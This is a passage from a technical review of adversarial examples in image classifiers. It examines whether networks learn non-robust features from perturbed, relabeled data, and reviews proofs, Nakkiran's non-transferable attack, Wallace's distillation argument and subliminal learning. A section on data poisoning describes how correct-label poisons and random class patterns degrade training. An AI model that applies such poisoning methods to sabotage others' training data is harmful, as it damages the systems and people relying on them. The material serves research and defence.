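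A plain averaging rule does not make this adjustment. Its weights on the same perturbed data would be the averages, (−0.99, 0.20), and it would classify only 16% of clean inputs correctly. It would need a budget above 8 to beat chance.

### When flipped labels work

The same calculation works for any μ and Σ. Write w = Σ⁻¹μ for the first classifier's weights. The inputs labeled +1 after the attack have the average −μ + εw/‖w‖, and their covariance is still Σ because every one of them has moved by the same vector. The second classifier's weights are therefore

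v = Σ⁻¹(−μ + εw/‖w‖)

It beats chance on clean data when ⟨v, μ⟩ is positive. Multiplying out gives ⟨v, μ⟩ = ε‖w‖ − ⟨w, μ⟩, so the condition is

ε > ⟨w, μ⟩/‖w‖

The right-hand side is the distance from a class average to the first classifier's boundary, which is 0.125 in the example. So with flipped labels, the attack must be strong enough to move the average input across that boundary. By contrast, when labels were random, the second classifier learned as much from failed attacks as from successful ones.

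| Budget ε | Inputs the first classifier assigns to the target | Second classifier's accuracy on clean data |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 9.0% | 1.7% |
| 0.10 | 32.8% | 15.8% |
| 0.15 | 67.3% | 76.1% |
| 0.20 | 91.0% | 91.1% |
| 0.30 | 99.9% | 95.5% |
| 0.50 | 100% | 96.9% |

Two round clouds meet the same condition, but an attack strong enough to succeed on them moves the input into the other cloud. In the two-feature example, the class averages are about 2 units apart, but the boundary passes within 0.125 of each average, so the attack can cross it while leaving the robust feature almost unchanged.

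The condition can also be stated using the 2019 definitions. Suppose we treat the first classifier's score ⟨w, x⟩ as a feature. An attack of size ε lowers its average agreement with the true label from ⟨w, μ⟩ to ⟨w, μ⟩ − ε‖w‖, apart from the scaling to variance 1. The feature is useful but non-robust when the second number is negative. In this Gaussian model, flipped labels therefore work exactly when the score is useful but non-robust, whereas random labels can also work when it is robust.

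Replacing the first classifier with one that uses only the robust feature reproduces the control experiment. The attack then moves the robust average from −1 to −0.7 and leaves the non-robust average at −0.1. Both features point to the old class, and the second classifier gets 1.3% of clean inputs right.

The outcome also depends on how reliable the visible feature is. If the robust averages were +5 and −5 instead of +1 and −1, the boundary would be 0.72 from each class average, and a budget of 0.3 would no longer be enough. This may partly explain why accuracy fell so sharply on MNIST, where the digits are easy to tell apart.

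### The Gaussian model in the 2019 paper

The likelihood rule comes from the theoretical section of the paper by Ilyas and colleagues, who used it to study vulnerability. Their model has two Gaussian classes with means μ and −μ and a shared covariance Σ. The attacker's limit is in Euclidean distance, but the classifier responds to Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input has moved in standard deviations of the data. In the two-feature example, a step of 0.1 is a tenth of a standard deviation along the robust feature and two standard deviations along the other.

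Their first theorem expresses vulnerability as a mismatch between these two metrics. Instead of a fixed budget, the attacker pays a penalty C for each unit of length. The attack then raises the loss by a sum with one term for each direction of the data,

(1 + 1/(Cσ² − 1))² − 1

where σ² is the variance in that direction. The term is largest where the variance is small. The loss here measures how well the fitted Gaussian describes the inputs, not how often the classifier errs.

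The second theorem shows that robust training leaves the learned averages unchanged but blends the learned covariance with the identity matrix, so the classifier gives less weight to low-variance directions. The third theorem shows that, in the worst case over μ, robust training brings the classifier's gradient closer to the line between the two class averages.

None of the three theorems covers relabeling, although the model contains what is needed to explain the deterministic result, as the two-feature calculation shows.

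### Flipped labels on nearly orthogonal data

Neither of the later proofs establishes the deterministic result for perturbed images in a setting like the original experiment. Kumano and colleagues come closest in the paper on nearly orthogonal data. Their formula for the second network's boundary holds for any labels, and when every label flips it becomes

G(z) = −Σ λ′_n y_n ⟨x_n, z⟩ / Σ λ′_n + ε F(z)/‖q‖

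They prove that for deterministic labels both terms grow at the same rate as N and d increase, if neither sum cancels internally. They take this to suggest that learning from perturbations is feasible. But the terms now oppose each other, and equal growth rates do not determine which is larger.

If the images are exactly orthogonal and have equal length, all the weights are equal and G(z) is a positive multiple of (c − 1)F(z), where c is the budget divided by the distance from a training image to the first network's boundary. For the orthogonality condition to hold for every choice of labels, c must be below 0.155. Then c − 1 is negative, so the second network gives the opposite answer to the first on every input. At such budgets, the theorem predicts complete failure with flipped labels.

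A larger budget can restore the result. At c = 2, the attack reflects every training image across the first network's boundary. Reflection preserves lengths and angles, so the perturbed images are still exactly orthogonal and the theorem of Frei and colleagues applies again. The factor c − 1 is +1, and the two networks agree everywhere. With 10,000 training images, the perturbation is only 2% as long as the image.

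This proves that a network can learn from flipped labels, but only for a very special dataset. It also lacks the conflict that makes the experiment surprising, because the attack reverses all the evidence the first network uses and leaves no robust feature pointing to the old class.

### The added assumption in Appendix H

To represent that conflict, Kumano and colleagues add an assumption in Appendix H of the same paper. It has three parts:

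- Each training image is the sum of a robust part and a non-robust part.
- The parts of different images are nearly orthogonal to one another.
- The first network's boundary depends only on the non-robust parts, so F(z) = Σ λ_n y_n ⟨x_n^non, z⟩.

The attack then adds only non-robust content. For a test image made up of many non-robust parts, each with a coefficient of order 1/√N, the appendix finds that F(z) is of order √N and the sum over the mislabeled images is of order 1. The perturbations would therefore outweigh the images' contribution once the training set is large enough.

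The assumption does not imply the estimate of order 1, which would be correct for random labels because their signs cancel. When every label flips, the sum over the mislabeled images contains −Σ λ′_n y_n ⟨x_n^non, z⟩. This is the first network's decision function with a minus sign and slightly different weights, so it also has order √N. The robust parts could offset it by coincidence, but the assumption does not require them to. The two terms are again of equal order and opposite sign.

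The third part of the assumption is also a problem. According to the theorem of Frei and colleagues, the boundary contains each whole training image, including the robust part. The appendix applies this theorem in full to the second network but exempts the first. Kumano and colleagues support the exemption with experiments suggesting that standard networks focus on non-robust features. But a network can focus on non-robust features without ignoring robust ones, and in the control experiment a network with standard training learned the visible objects well when the perturbations carried little information.

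Accepting the exemption does not resolve the question either. Suppose all the parts are exactly orthogonal, and the non-robust part accounts for a share a of each image's squared length. For a test image that contains both parts in the same proportion, the perturbations outweigh the visible content only if the budget is more than 1/a times the distance to the first network's boundary, or ten times the distance when a = 10%. The orthogonality condition permits a large enough budget only if a is at least about 43%, even in the most favorable case of γ close to 1.

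In the main text, Kumano and colleagues describe the appendix only as an attempt to examine flipped labels. The appendix gives a plausible mechanism, in which the attack changes one kind of feature and leaves the other alone, but it does not validly prove that this mechanism prevails.

### Flipped labels in very wide networks

The theorems on wide networks in the main text of the later paper assume random targets. Kumano and colleagues derive them from two more general results in an appendix, Theorems D.17 and D.18, which allow any labels. For the identity loss, the second margin condition in both theorems can be written as

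|ĝ(z)| > C(1/T_f + (√d/ε)(1/T_g + M(z)))

where M(z) measures how much the new labels fail to cancel. Its definition depends on what the second network trains on:

- **Perturbations alone (D.17):** M(z) = |(1/N) Σ t_n Φ(r_n, z)|
- **Perturbed images (D.18):** M(z) = |(1/N) Σ t_n Φ(x_n + r_n, z)(⟨x_n, z⟩ + 1)|

In Theorem D.17, Φ is below 1, so M(z) is also below 1 whatever the labels are. The left-hand side of the condition can be of order d, so with enough pixels and a budget that grows like √d, the condition can hold even if every label flips. The theorem therefore covers flipped labels, but in this version the second network is not trained on the images, so no visible content can mislead it.

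In Theorem D.18, which includes the images, flipped labels make M(z) large. With t_n = −y_n, the sum is almost the same as f̂(z), the quantity that determines the first network's prediction. On images where Φ varies little, ĝ(z) is no larger than f̂(z), so the condition requires √d/ε to be at most a constant, which means the budget ε must be at least of order √d. For CIFAR-10, √d is about 55, which is the length of a completely white image and 111 times the usual budget. A smaller budget could suffice for an image with small M(z) and large ĝ(z), but the theorem does not identify such images.

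Learning may still succeed when a sufficient condition for it is not met, but with the identity loss it can fail. Where Φ is nearly constant, a lazy network trained with this loss behaves like the averaging rule, which fails with flipped labels unless the budget exceeds the length of (1/N) Σ y_n x_n. For two equally common classes, that length is half the distance between the class averages.

Other losses may behave differently. The second classifier in the two-feature example succeeded because it weighted features by their reliability, which the logistic loss encourages and the identity loss does not. Theorem D.18 allows the logistic loss, but its condition then contains integrals of the loss's slope over training, which Kumano and colleagues do not evaluate. Proving the deterministic result would require showing that training makes the misleading sum small compared with the contribution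 of the perturbations.

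## When do perturbations fool a network but teach nothing about clean images?

The perturbations in the 2019 experiment had three separate properties: they fooled the first network, a second network could learn their labels, and what it learned worked on clean images. In the linear model, the second classifier learned a great deal from failed attacks, which did not change the first classifier's predictions. Other perturbations fool a network nearly every time, or have labels that even a linear classifier can learn, but contain nothing that helps classify clean photographs.

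### An attack that spares ten other networks

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built perturbations that fool one network and almost no others. Suppose an ordinary attack changes a picture of a dog to make a network classify it as a plane. Planes usually appear against a blue sky, so the gradient may make the picture slightly bluer, which is a real clue to the class. The rest of the gradient may reflect quirks of the attacked network. Nakkiran tried to build perturbations from these quirks alone, without the real clues.

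1. Train a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. This is the first network, f.
2. Train ten more ResNet-18s, f₁ to f₁₀, for the same task from different random starting weights.
3. Take an image x of class y and a target class t. Use projected gradient descent to find a nearby image x′ that minimizes L(f, x′, t) + the average of L(f_i, x′, y) over the ten networks.
4. Test x′ on another newly trained ResNet-18 that played no part in the attack.

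The first term of the loss moves the first network's prediction towards the target class, and the second keeps the other ten networks' predictions on the true class. The second term has almost no gradient while those ten networks give the true class a high probability. Its gradient grows once their predictions start to shift towards the target, and this counteracts the shift.

Nakkiran then repeated the deterministic relabeling experiment with both attacks. The Euclidean budget was 2.5, five times what Ilyas and colleagues used, and the L∞ budget was 8/255. In the table, "shifted labels" means that the next class counts as the correct answer.

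| | Ordinary attack, L2 | Nakkiran's attack, L2 | Ordinary attack, L∞ | Nakkiran's attack, L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fools the first network | 99.9% | 99.3% | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Fools a new network | 82.5% | 1.7% | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Second network's accuracy, true labels | 33.2% | 2.8% | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| Second network's accuracy, shifted labels | 27.3% | 70.8% | 40.4% | 75.9% |

The new attack fools the first network as reliably as the ordinary one, but a second network trained on the results learns to give the visible objects their shifted, incorrect labels. On clean images, it matches the shifted labels 70.8% of the time, whereas a network trained on clean images with shifted labels should match them more than 90% of the time. The perturbations therefore probably had some effect on training. They may have given the second network another way to fit its labels that doesn't work on clean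 images.

The score on true labels may be low because the perturbations lack features of the target class, as Nakkiran intended. But the term that keeps the ten networks correct could also strengthen features of the original class, which the deterministic set pairs with a wrong label. Random relabeling separates these causes because features of the original class then don't predict the label. When Crawford and colleagues ran both versions, Nakkiran's attack reduced accuracy from 33.4% to 7.8% with deterministic labels and from 62.0% to 11.3% with random ones. The 11.3% is barely above chance, even though the visible content gave the network no conflicting pattern to learn, so the perturbations contained almost no usable information about the target class.

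### Transfer and learnability

In a reply printed with Nakkiran's article, Ilyas and colleagues accept the result but argue that fixing every "bug" would still leave the adversarial examples that come from useful features. Their second network relied more on the perturbations than on the visible objects, which they cite as evidence that an ordinary attack does more than leak a few features by accident.

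That argument holds for their own attack but not for every ordinary attack. In Nakkiran's L2 replication, the second network relied on the perturbations only slightly more than on the visible objects, by 33.2% to 27.3%. With the ordinary L∞ attack, it relied more on the visible objects, by 40.4% to 23.7%.

The reply also connects the result to transfer. Among the several network designs compared in the 2019 paper, those more easily fooled by another network's perturbations also learned more from the deterministic set. Ilyas and colleagues attributed both effects to shared non-robust features. If two networks use the same fragile pattern, both will respond when an attack changes it, and one can learn the pattern from the other's perturbations. They report that Nakkiran's dataset, with almost no transfer and almost no learning, falls on the same trend line.

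A trend across a few designs is weak evidence, since designs differ in many ways. Nakkiran's experiment is stronger evidence because it kept the design fixed and changed the attack. When the perturbations no longer transferred between networks, the second network could no longer learn to classify clean images from them. This result also matters for whether the second network only copies the first.

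### Black and white squares

Nakkiran's other example needs no special attack. The task is to tell all-white images from all-black ones, with every color value at +1 or −1 plus random noise of up to 0.1. One label in ten is wrong. A linear classifier can recognize the color even if an attacker changes every value by up to 0.9. Nakkiran rejects the 2019 definition of a non-robust feature and argues that this dataset has none under any reasonable definition.

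Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it fit 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 per value could then flip its prediction on almost every test image. Stopping after one pass through the training data produced a robust network.

The vulnerability comes from memorizing wrong labels. Suppose two white images, one labeled "white" and the other "black", differ only in their pixel noise. At CIFAR-10 size they are typically about 4.5 apart in Euclidean distance, while a white and a black image are about 111 apart. To fit both labels, the network has to change its output sharply over a short distance. The networks in Kumano and colleagues' first proof also memorize wrong labels, but they can do it with a flat boundary because their training images are nearly orthogonal.

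Nakkiran's squares example shows that small perturbations can fool a network even when its data contain no fragile features. Nakkiran did not train a second network on perturbed squares, so the example does not show what a network would learn from them.

### Labels that a linear classifier can learn

Zhang, Yu, Lu and He proved in *Adversarial Noises Are Linearly Separable for (Nearly) Random Neural Networks* (2022) that a linear classifier can learn the labels of one-step perturbations even when the attacked two-layer ReLU network is untrained and has random Gaussian weights. With two classes, the label can be either the original class or the target, because swapping them only reverses the sign of the classifier.

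The proof rests on the form of the gradient. At an input x, the gradient of the network's output is

∇f(x) = Σ a_j s_j(x) w_j

where s_j(x) is 1 if hidden unit j is on and 0 if it is off. If every unit were on, the gradient at every input would be the same vector, u = Σ a_j w_j. At a real input about half the units are on, so the gradient contains about half the terms of u. Its inner product with u averages 1/2. For 3,072 input values and 10,000 hidden units, the typical deviation from that average is only about 0.02, so the inner product is almost certain to be positive.

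An attack therefore moves the input along u to raise the output and against u to lower it. A linear classifier with weights u can classify any perturbation by whether the attack raised or lowered the output.

This simple version treats the on-off pattern as independent of the weights, although the weights determine it. Zhang and colleagues deal with the dependence by splitting the weights into a part along x, which decides which units are on, and a part at right angles to x, which stays random. They show that u separates all n perturbations with probability at least

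1 − 3Cn(e^(−c₁d) + e^(−c₂m))

where d is the number of input values, m is the number of hidden units, and C, c₁ and c₂ are constants. The same direction, computed from the starting weights, still works after lazy training, because the weights barely move and few units switch. The proof does not cover attacks with an L∞ limit, since taking the sign of each gradient value destroys the Gaussian structure it uses.

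The vector u depends only on the network, so it also separates perturbations of inputs the classifier has never seen. Zhang and colleagues confirmed this on CIFAR-10 by training a ResNet-18 at a very small learning rate of 0.001 and attacking it at regular intervals. At every stage, a linear classifier fitted the training perturbations perfectly and did well on perturbations of test images. When they raised the learning rate to 0.1, the perturbations became harder to separate, but a linear classifier still did better on them than on the photographs. A two-layer network fitted the perturbations perfectly.

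Success on new perturbations does not imply the success on clean images that Ilyas and colleagues found. A symmetry argument shows this for a linear classifier with no constant term, trained only on labeled perturbations from such a network. Reversing the sign of every output weight a_j gives an equally likely random network. It also reverses every perturbation, and therefore every prediction that the classifier makes on clean images. Averaged over random networks, the classifier's accuracy on a two-class problem is therefore exactly 50%, however well it predicts the labels of new perturbations.

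Such perturbations can fool their network too. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, found that one gradient step is enough to fool the same kind of untrained network. An attack can thus succeed, and its labels can be easy to learn, without any feature that helps on clean data. Only a test on clean images can show whether the perturbations contain such a feature.

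### Poisoned data with correct labels

Data poisoning, in which someone alters training data to damage the networks trained on them, provides more examples. Nakkiran pointed out that the 2019 experiment is a poisoning attack if one renames the labels. In the deterministic set, an image of class Y is perturbed towards class Y + 1 and labeled Y + 1, and the second network learns to predict the true class. Subtracting one from every label gives each training image its correct label again, but it also moves the network's predictions down by one. With the 2019 numbers, the network would give clean images the label of the preceding class 43.7% of the time, labeling cats as birds and dogs as deer.

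This attack relies on useful features, since clean cat images must contain the pattern that the network has learned to classify as "bird". Other poisons don't need such features. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, compared several attacks that left the labels correct and changed each color value by at most 8/255. A ResNet-18 trained on clean CIFAR-10 images reached 94.62% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 15.70% when the training images had been pushed towards a fixed wrong class by an ordinary attack, much as in Nakkiran's proposal.

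In another test, Tao and colleagues drew one random noise pattern for each class and added it to every image of that class. Accuracy fell to 10.12%, which is about chance. The patterns contain no information about the classes, and making them requires no first network. The ResNet-18 apparently learned the patterns and ignored the objects, although both predicted the labels. In a related test with a Euclidean budget, however, the random patterns did not harm a DenseNet-121. Adversarial training on the poisoned images brought the ResNet-18 back to 84.57%, close to the 85.18% it reached when adversarially trained on clean images.

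Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, use the same weakness to protect images from unauthorized training. Their method trains a linear classifier on the images and then computes a perturbation for each one. It aims to make the classifier able to predict the label from the perturbation alone, but unable to identify the image's class once the perturbation is subtracted. The owner publishes the resulting images. On CIFAR-10 the computation takes about 40 seconds, compared with 15 hours for one earlier method that uses deep networks.

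A ResNet-18 trained on the published images scored 12.77% on clean test images, down from 92.11%. When Liu and colleagues added perturbations from random training images to clean test images, the network's prediction matched the perturbation's label 96.36% of the time, regardless of the object in the picture. The network had learned a rule that works on new images only when they contain these perturbations.

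These perturbations contain class information because they come from a linear classifier trained on real images. But subtracting them reverses the direction of that information, so if anything it should mislead the network about clean images. The random class patterns are a clearer example of a label signal without class features.

### Sorting adversarial examples

Ordinary attacks might produce a mixture of useful features and quirks of one network. Crawford and colleagues tried to measure the proportions. They call an adversarial example an "adversarial bug" if the attack succeeded without adding or removing features of the data.

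Their measure uses four extra networks with the same design and training as the attacked one but different random starting weights. They average the four networks' predicted probabilities for the original image and, separately, for the perturbed image. They then compute the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, between the two averages, and divide it by the typical distance between clean images of the original class and clean images of the target class. A value near 1 means the perturbation changed the four networks' predictions as much as swapping the image for a real member of the target class would. A value near 0 means their predictions barely changed, which suggests a bug.

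The table shows what share of successful L∞ attacks on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-50 had a value below 0.10. Sharpness-aware minimization trains a network to find weights where small changes to them do not raise the loss much.

| Budget per color value | Standard training | Sharpness-aware minimization | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 42.8% |
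| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | – | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | – | 3.5% |

Against a standard network, bugs are common at very small budgets and almost absent at 8/255. The high percentages for adversarial training are based on far fewer successful attacks. At 5/255, the adversarially trained network still classified 78.8% of images correctly, compared with 0.7% for the standard network.

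Crawford and colleagues also estimated the smallest perturbation that changes the features a standard network uses. Its Euclidean length averaged 0.38, with a standard deviation of 0.21. The 2019 budget of 0.5 is slightly above that average, which fits the finding that the second network could learn from those perturbations. Sharpness-aware minimization left the average at 0.38, while adversarial training raised it to 1.61. Crawford and colleagues conclude that sharpness-aware minimization removes bugs without making the learned features more robust.

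They also tested the distinction by applying random crops, flips, rotations and color changes to the adversarial examples, as had been done to the attacked network's training images. Ordinary adversarial examples kept their target label 95.1% of the time. Those made with Nakkiran's attack kept it only 3.9% of the time, and 85.7% reverted to the correct class. Features that survive these changes in training should also survive them in an attack, so the difference supports the idea that the two attacks exploit different weaknesses.

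The percentages are less certain than the existence of the two kinds. The measure treats anything similar networks share as a feature of the data, so it would count a quirk common to all ResNet-50s as a feature, and a real pattern that only one network had learned as a bug. A small perturbation also affects the other networks less, even when it points in a direction they share, so the measure could overstate the proportion of bugs at small budgets. Crawford and colleagues accept that the two kinds probably form a continuum and that the measure may fail where training runs differ a lot.

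### Where the proofs rule these perturbations out

In both proofs, Kumano and colleagues define the attack without a term that keeps other networks correct, which excludes Nakkiran's perturbations. Every perturbation points straight across the first network's flat boundary in the proof for nearly orthogonal data, and follows the first network's plain gradient in the proof for wide networks.

For nearly orthogonal data, changing the attack would make no difference, because no perturbation can fool only one network. Training ends at the smallest weights that classify every example with a fixed margin. Once the labels have determined the slopes of the leaky ReLU, finding those weights means minimizing a sum of squares under linear constraints, a problem with exactly one solution. Networks that train on the same images from different random starting weights therefore end up with the same decision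 boundary, and a perturbation that moves an image across it fools all of them.

Very wide networks leave room for differences. The gradient of the first network at x is T_f q(x) + ξ, where q(x) is the weighted sum of training images and ξ comes mostly from the random starting weights. In the limit of infinite width, every network trained on the same images for the same time has the same q(x), but each has its own ξ. With two classes and the identity loss, a step of Nakkiran's attack follows

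t (∇f(x) − average of ∇f_i(x)) = t (ξ − average of ξ_i)

The learned part cancels completely. The rest comes from the starting weights, mainly those of the first network, so the step still changes that network's output and can fool it if the budget is large enough. A newly trained network has independent starting weights, so its output hardly changes, which matches the loss of transfer in the experiment.

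A second network trained on these perturbations would receive a label signal like the one Zhang and colleagues found in untrained networks. It could learn the labels from the random direction, but the perturbations would lack the weighted sum of training images, which the theorem needs for agreement on clean images. The ResNets in Nakkiran's experiment were not lazy, so this calculation offers an explanation of that result but does not prove it.

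## Is the second network only copying the first?

An attack computes its perturbations from the first network's gradient, so the perturbations carry part of what that network has learned. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, concluded that perturbation learning is a form of distillation, in which a new network (the student) is trained on the outputs of a trained one (the teacher). On this view, the second network does well because the wrong labels come from a trained network and carry information about it. Wallace supported this by obtaining similar results without perturbing any images.

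### Wrong labels on unaltered images

Wallace trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for two passes through the data, which gave it 62.5% accuracy on the training images and 63.1% on the test images. Wallace then had this network label all 50,000 training images and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong, leaving the images unaltered and using the network's wrong labels. A new ResNet-18, trained from fresh random weights on only these mislabeled images, classified 49.7% of the test images correctly.

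A small calculation shows how such copying can happen. Suppose each input consists of two independent numbers, both averaging +1 in class +1 and −1 in class −1, with a standard deviation of 1. The first classifier uses only the sign of the first number, so it is right 84.1% of the time. Suppose we then keep only its mistakes and label them with its predictions. Every label is wrong, but the sign of the first number matches all of them because the classifier used that sign to produce them. The sign of the second number usually matches the true class, so it disagrees with most of the labels. With unlimited data, the first classifier's rule is the only linear rule that fits every label, so a second linear classifier that fits them is also right on 84.1% of ordinary inputs.

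Something similar probably happens with photographs. Engstrom and colleagues suggest that a moderately accurate network might associate green backgrounds with frogs and so label a horse on grass "frog". A new network trained on that picture learns the same association, which helps it recognize real frogs.

Another of Wallace's experiments used images from a different task. A simple convolutional network trained on MNIST digits reached 99.1% accuracy. Wallace ran it on the Fashion-MNIST training images and saved its predictions as labels, so a dress, for example, was labeled "8". A new network trained only on these clothing images and their assigned labels then classified 91.04% of the MNIST test digits correctly. Accuracy rose to 94.5% when Wallace normalized the clothing images with MNIST's mean and variance.

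Wallace did use adversarial perturbations in a two-dimensional example. A small network learned random labels for 32 random points in a square. Wallace moved the points by up to 0.12 in each coordinate until the network's predictions changed, then trained a new network on the moved points, labeled with the changed predictions. The new network gave 23 of the 32 original points their original labels. Random guessing would do at least that well about 1% of the time. A single run on 32 points is weak evidence, but because the labels were random, the data contained no class pattern, and the new network could only have recovered labels that the first had memorized.

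Wallace concludes that the perturbations in the 2019 experiment "are not necessary to enable learning." Networks can learn from wrong labels without such perturbations, but this does not show that the perturbations in that experiment lacked information. In Wallace's image experiments, a trained network labels a fixed image, so the label depends on the visible content, whereas in the random set of Ilyas and colleagues it does not. A second network trained on the random set therefore has little to learn from except the perturbations. Wallace found another way to pass on what a trained network has learned through a mislabeled dataset, which does not weaken the evidence about perturbations.

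### Copying weights and copying features

Engstrom and colleagues, the six researchers who wrote the 2019 paper, replied that the second network cannot be copying the first one's weights, because the effect also appears when the two networks have different architectures. The weights of a ResNet-50 don't correspond to those of a network with another architecture.

Ilyas and colleagues had made the same check on two other datasets. For each training image, they changed the pixels of an unrelated image until the first network's last hidden layer responded to both images in nearly the same way, then gave the changed image the training image's label. With a standard first network, the new images mostly still looked like the unrelated ones, and a new network trained on them was accurate on clean images but had almost no robustness. With a robust first network, ordinary training on the new images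 produced a network that also kept good accuracy under attack. Both findings held when the new network had a different architecture.

These results rule out copied weights, which Wallace had not proposed. Wallace wrote of recovering the original model's features and "a functionally similar model", and networks with different designs can compute similar functions. The two datasets even suggest fairly detailed copying, since each new network took on the robustness or fragility of the network used to make its data.

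Engstrom and colleagues accept that the second network copies features from the first and say this is their own hypothesis. They argue that copying useless patterns would have made the second network fail on clean images. They add that ordinary training could be seen as distilling the people who labeled the images.

This is their most persuasive argument, because distillation alone does not explain why the copy is accurate. The original has to be accurate, and the copy has to learn the patterns that make the original accurate. But their example of the green background shows that learning from a trained network's mistakes is not by itself evidence of non-robust features, since a green background is a visible feature that a small perturbation cannot remove. The deterministic set provides better evidence of non-robust features.

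### How much do the labels determine?

Engstrom and colleagues also argue that a limited number of labels is not enough to determine a deep network. They say that d + 1 random points, labeled consistently with a linear classifier with d inputs, are enough to recover that classifier. Strictly, this requires the classifier's numerical scores, since class labels alone leave a range of possible boundaries. Deep networks are far more flexible. Their VC dimension, the largest number of points that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way, exceeds the size of the training set, so many networks can fit the same labels and disagree on other inputs. Engstrom and colleagues cite work by Milli and colleagues, who could not reconstruct a ResNet-18 from its predictions on random Gaussian inputs.

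The argument from flexibility would also rule out ordinary learning, because correct labels on clean photographs do not single out one network either. Yet standard training usually finds one that works on new photographs. The outcome depends on the training method and the inputs as well as the number of labels. Wallace recovered most of a digit classifier's ability using pictures of clothing, though that task is much easier than a ResNet-18's. Milli and colleagues found that Gaussian noise was not enough, and Kumano and colleagues similarly found that a network learned nothing about CIFAR-10 photographs from perturbed noise.

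The second networks in the 2019 experiment were not close copies of the first. If the first network classified about 95% of the clean CIFAR-10 test images correctly, the second networks, which scored lower, must have labeled at least 32% of those images differently from it in the random case and at least 51% in the deterministic case.

### Consistent labels are neither sufficient nor necessary

The reply ends with Nakkiran's perturbations, which fool one network but not others like it. The first network predicts the assigned label for nearly all of Nakkiran's training examples, but a second network trained on them failed on clean images. Engstrom and colleagues point out that the distillation account doesn't explain why this dataset gives a different result from one made with an ordinary attack.

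They are right about the simple version of that account, in which enough consistent examples transfer the first network's abilities. Distillation could still be the explanation if Nakkiran's perturbations carry only the first network's quirks, while ordinary perturbations also carry patterns that other networks share. But that explanation depends on which patterns the perturbations contain and whether those patterns predict the classes of clean images, the questions the feature hypothesis was meant to answer.

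The linear model shows that the labels don't need to match the first classifier's predictions either. In its worked example, nearly all attacks towards the other class fail, so with random targets about half the labels contradict the first classifier's predictions for the perturbed inputs, yet the second classifier still learns from them. The same mismatch arises in the proof for nearly orthogonal data, where the permitted perturbations of real images never fool the first network.

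In these cases the first network's knowledge is transferred through its gradient, which sets the direction in which each image is changed. A broad definition of "distillation" could include this. But in Wallace's two image experiments, the first network's knowledge was transferred only through its choice of labels, so they do not test transfer through the gradient.

### The theorems are about imitation

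The main theorems in both papers by Kumano and colleagues conclude that the two networks' outputs have the same sign, so the networks predict the same class. This conclusion does not involve the test input's true class. In the paper on wide networks, Kumano and colleagues say that they do not consider whether the first network classifies its training data perfectly, only whether the second can "mimic the predictions" of the first.

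Agreement with the first network makes the second network accurate on clean data only if the first is accurate. The second network's accuracy can be lower than the first's by at most the share of inputs on which they disagree. If the first is right on 95% of test images and the two agree on 90%, the second is right on at least 85%.

The synthetic tests for the first proof are an extreme case because the second network recovered labels that had been assigned by coin flip. No classifier could predict such labels for new inputs better than chance.

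In the linear model, agreement can be high even when there is nothing to learn. The earlier worked example, with 1,000 input values, 10,000 training examples and a budget of 1, becomes such a case if the classes do not differ and the original labels are assigned at random.

1. The first classifier's weights w now consist only of leftover noise, with a length of about 0.32.
2. The second classifier's weights have two nearly perpendicular parts. The relabeled inputs contribute noise of length 0.32, and the perturbations contribute a vector of length 1 along w.
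3. The angle between the two sets of weights is about 17.5 degrees.
4. Two flat boundaries through the origin at that angle disagree on 17.5/180 of new Gaussian inputs, or about 10%.

The classifiers therefore agree on about 90% of new inputs, and each is right on 50%.

In the proofs, Kumano and colleagues use "class features" to mean the labeled training images that add up to form a perturbation. These sums are informative about real classes only if the labels follow a pattern that also holds for new data. The theorems explain how perturbations pass what the first network learned to the second, but they don't show whether the first network learned anything useful.

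### One network's quirks or the lessons of the data?

The second network could copy only what any network would learn from the clean images, or it could also copy peculiarities of the first network. In the proof for nearly orthogonal data, there is no difference between the two, because training leads to the same boundary from any starting weights. The second network therefore agrees with the first exactly as much as with any other network trained on the clean images.

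Very wide networks differ because their starting weights are random, but they share a weighted sum of training images. The theorem relies on this sum and treats the effect of the starting weights as an error. In both proofs, the second network copies the first by learning what the first learned from the clean training data. Wallace's account and the feature hypothesis are compatible here if some of what the first network learned generalizes.

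For deep networks, one could test this by training a third network on clean images and looking at the images that it and the first network classify differently. If the second network agreed with the first much more often than with the third on those images, it would have copied the first network in particular. Wallace does not report such a comparison, and Kumano and colleagues plot the second network's agreement only with the first.

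### Subliminal learning needs more in common

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described a related effect called subliminal learning, in which a teacher network passes a trait to a student through data that appear unrelated to the trait. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) summarize the theorem behind it in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. If the teacher and student start from the same weights, gradient descent on the teacher's outputs moves the student, under suitable conditions, in a direction aligned with the teacher.

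A short calculation gives the idea. Suppose training has moved the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ from the shared starting point, and the student is still there. Choose any input and any single output of the network, and let J be the list of slopes of that output with respect to the weights. The teacher's output then exceeds the student's by about ⟨J, Δ⟩. A gradient step of rate η that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights by a positive multiple of

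η ⟨J, Δ⟩ J

The inner product of this step with Δ is never negative, because it is a positive multiple of η⟨J, Δ⟩². The student therefore moves towards the teacher or at a right angle to that direction, and *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) also describes it this way. If the student and teacher start from different weights, the difference in their outputs also includes the mismatch between the two starting networks, which can push the student in any direction, so the guarantee no longer holds.

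*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) describes an experiment by Cloud and colleagues in which a teacher network learned to classify MNIST digits with ten outputs. A student trained to match only three other outputs of the teacher still scored over 50% on the MNIST test images. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) explain in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* that the teacher's training never uses these extra outputs directly, and that the student can learn to match them on pure noise. They call shared initialization "a strict prerequisite" in this setting.

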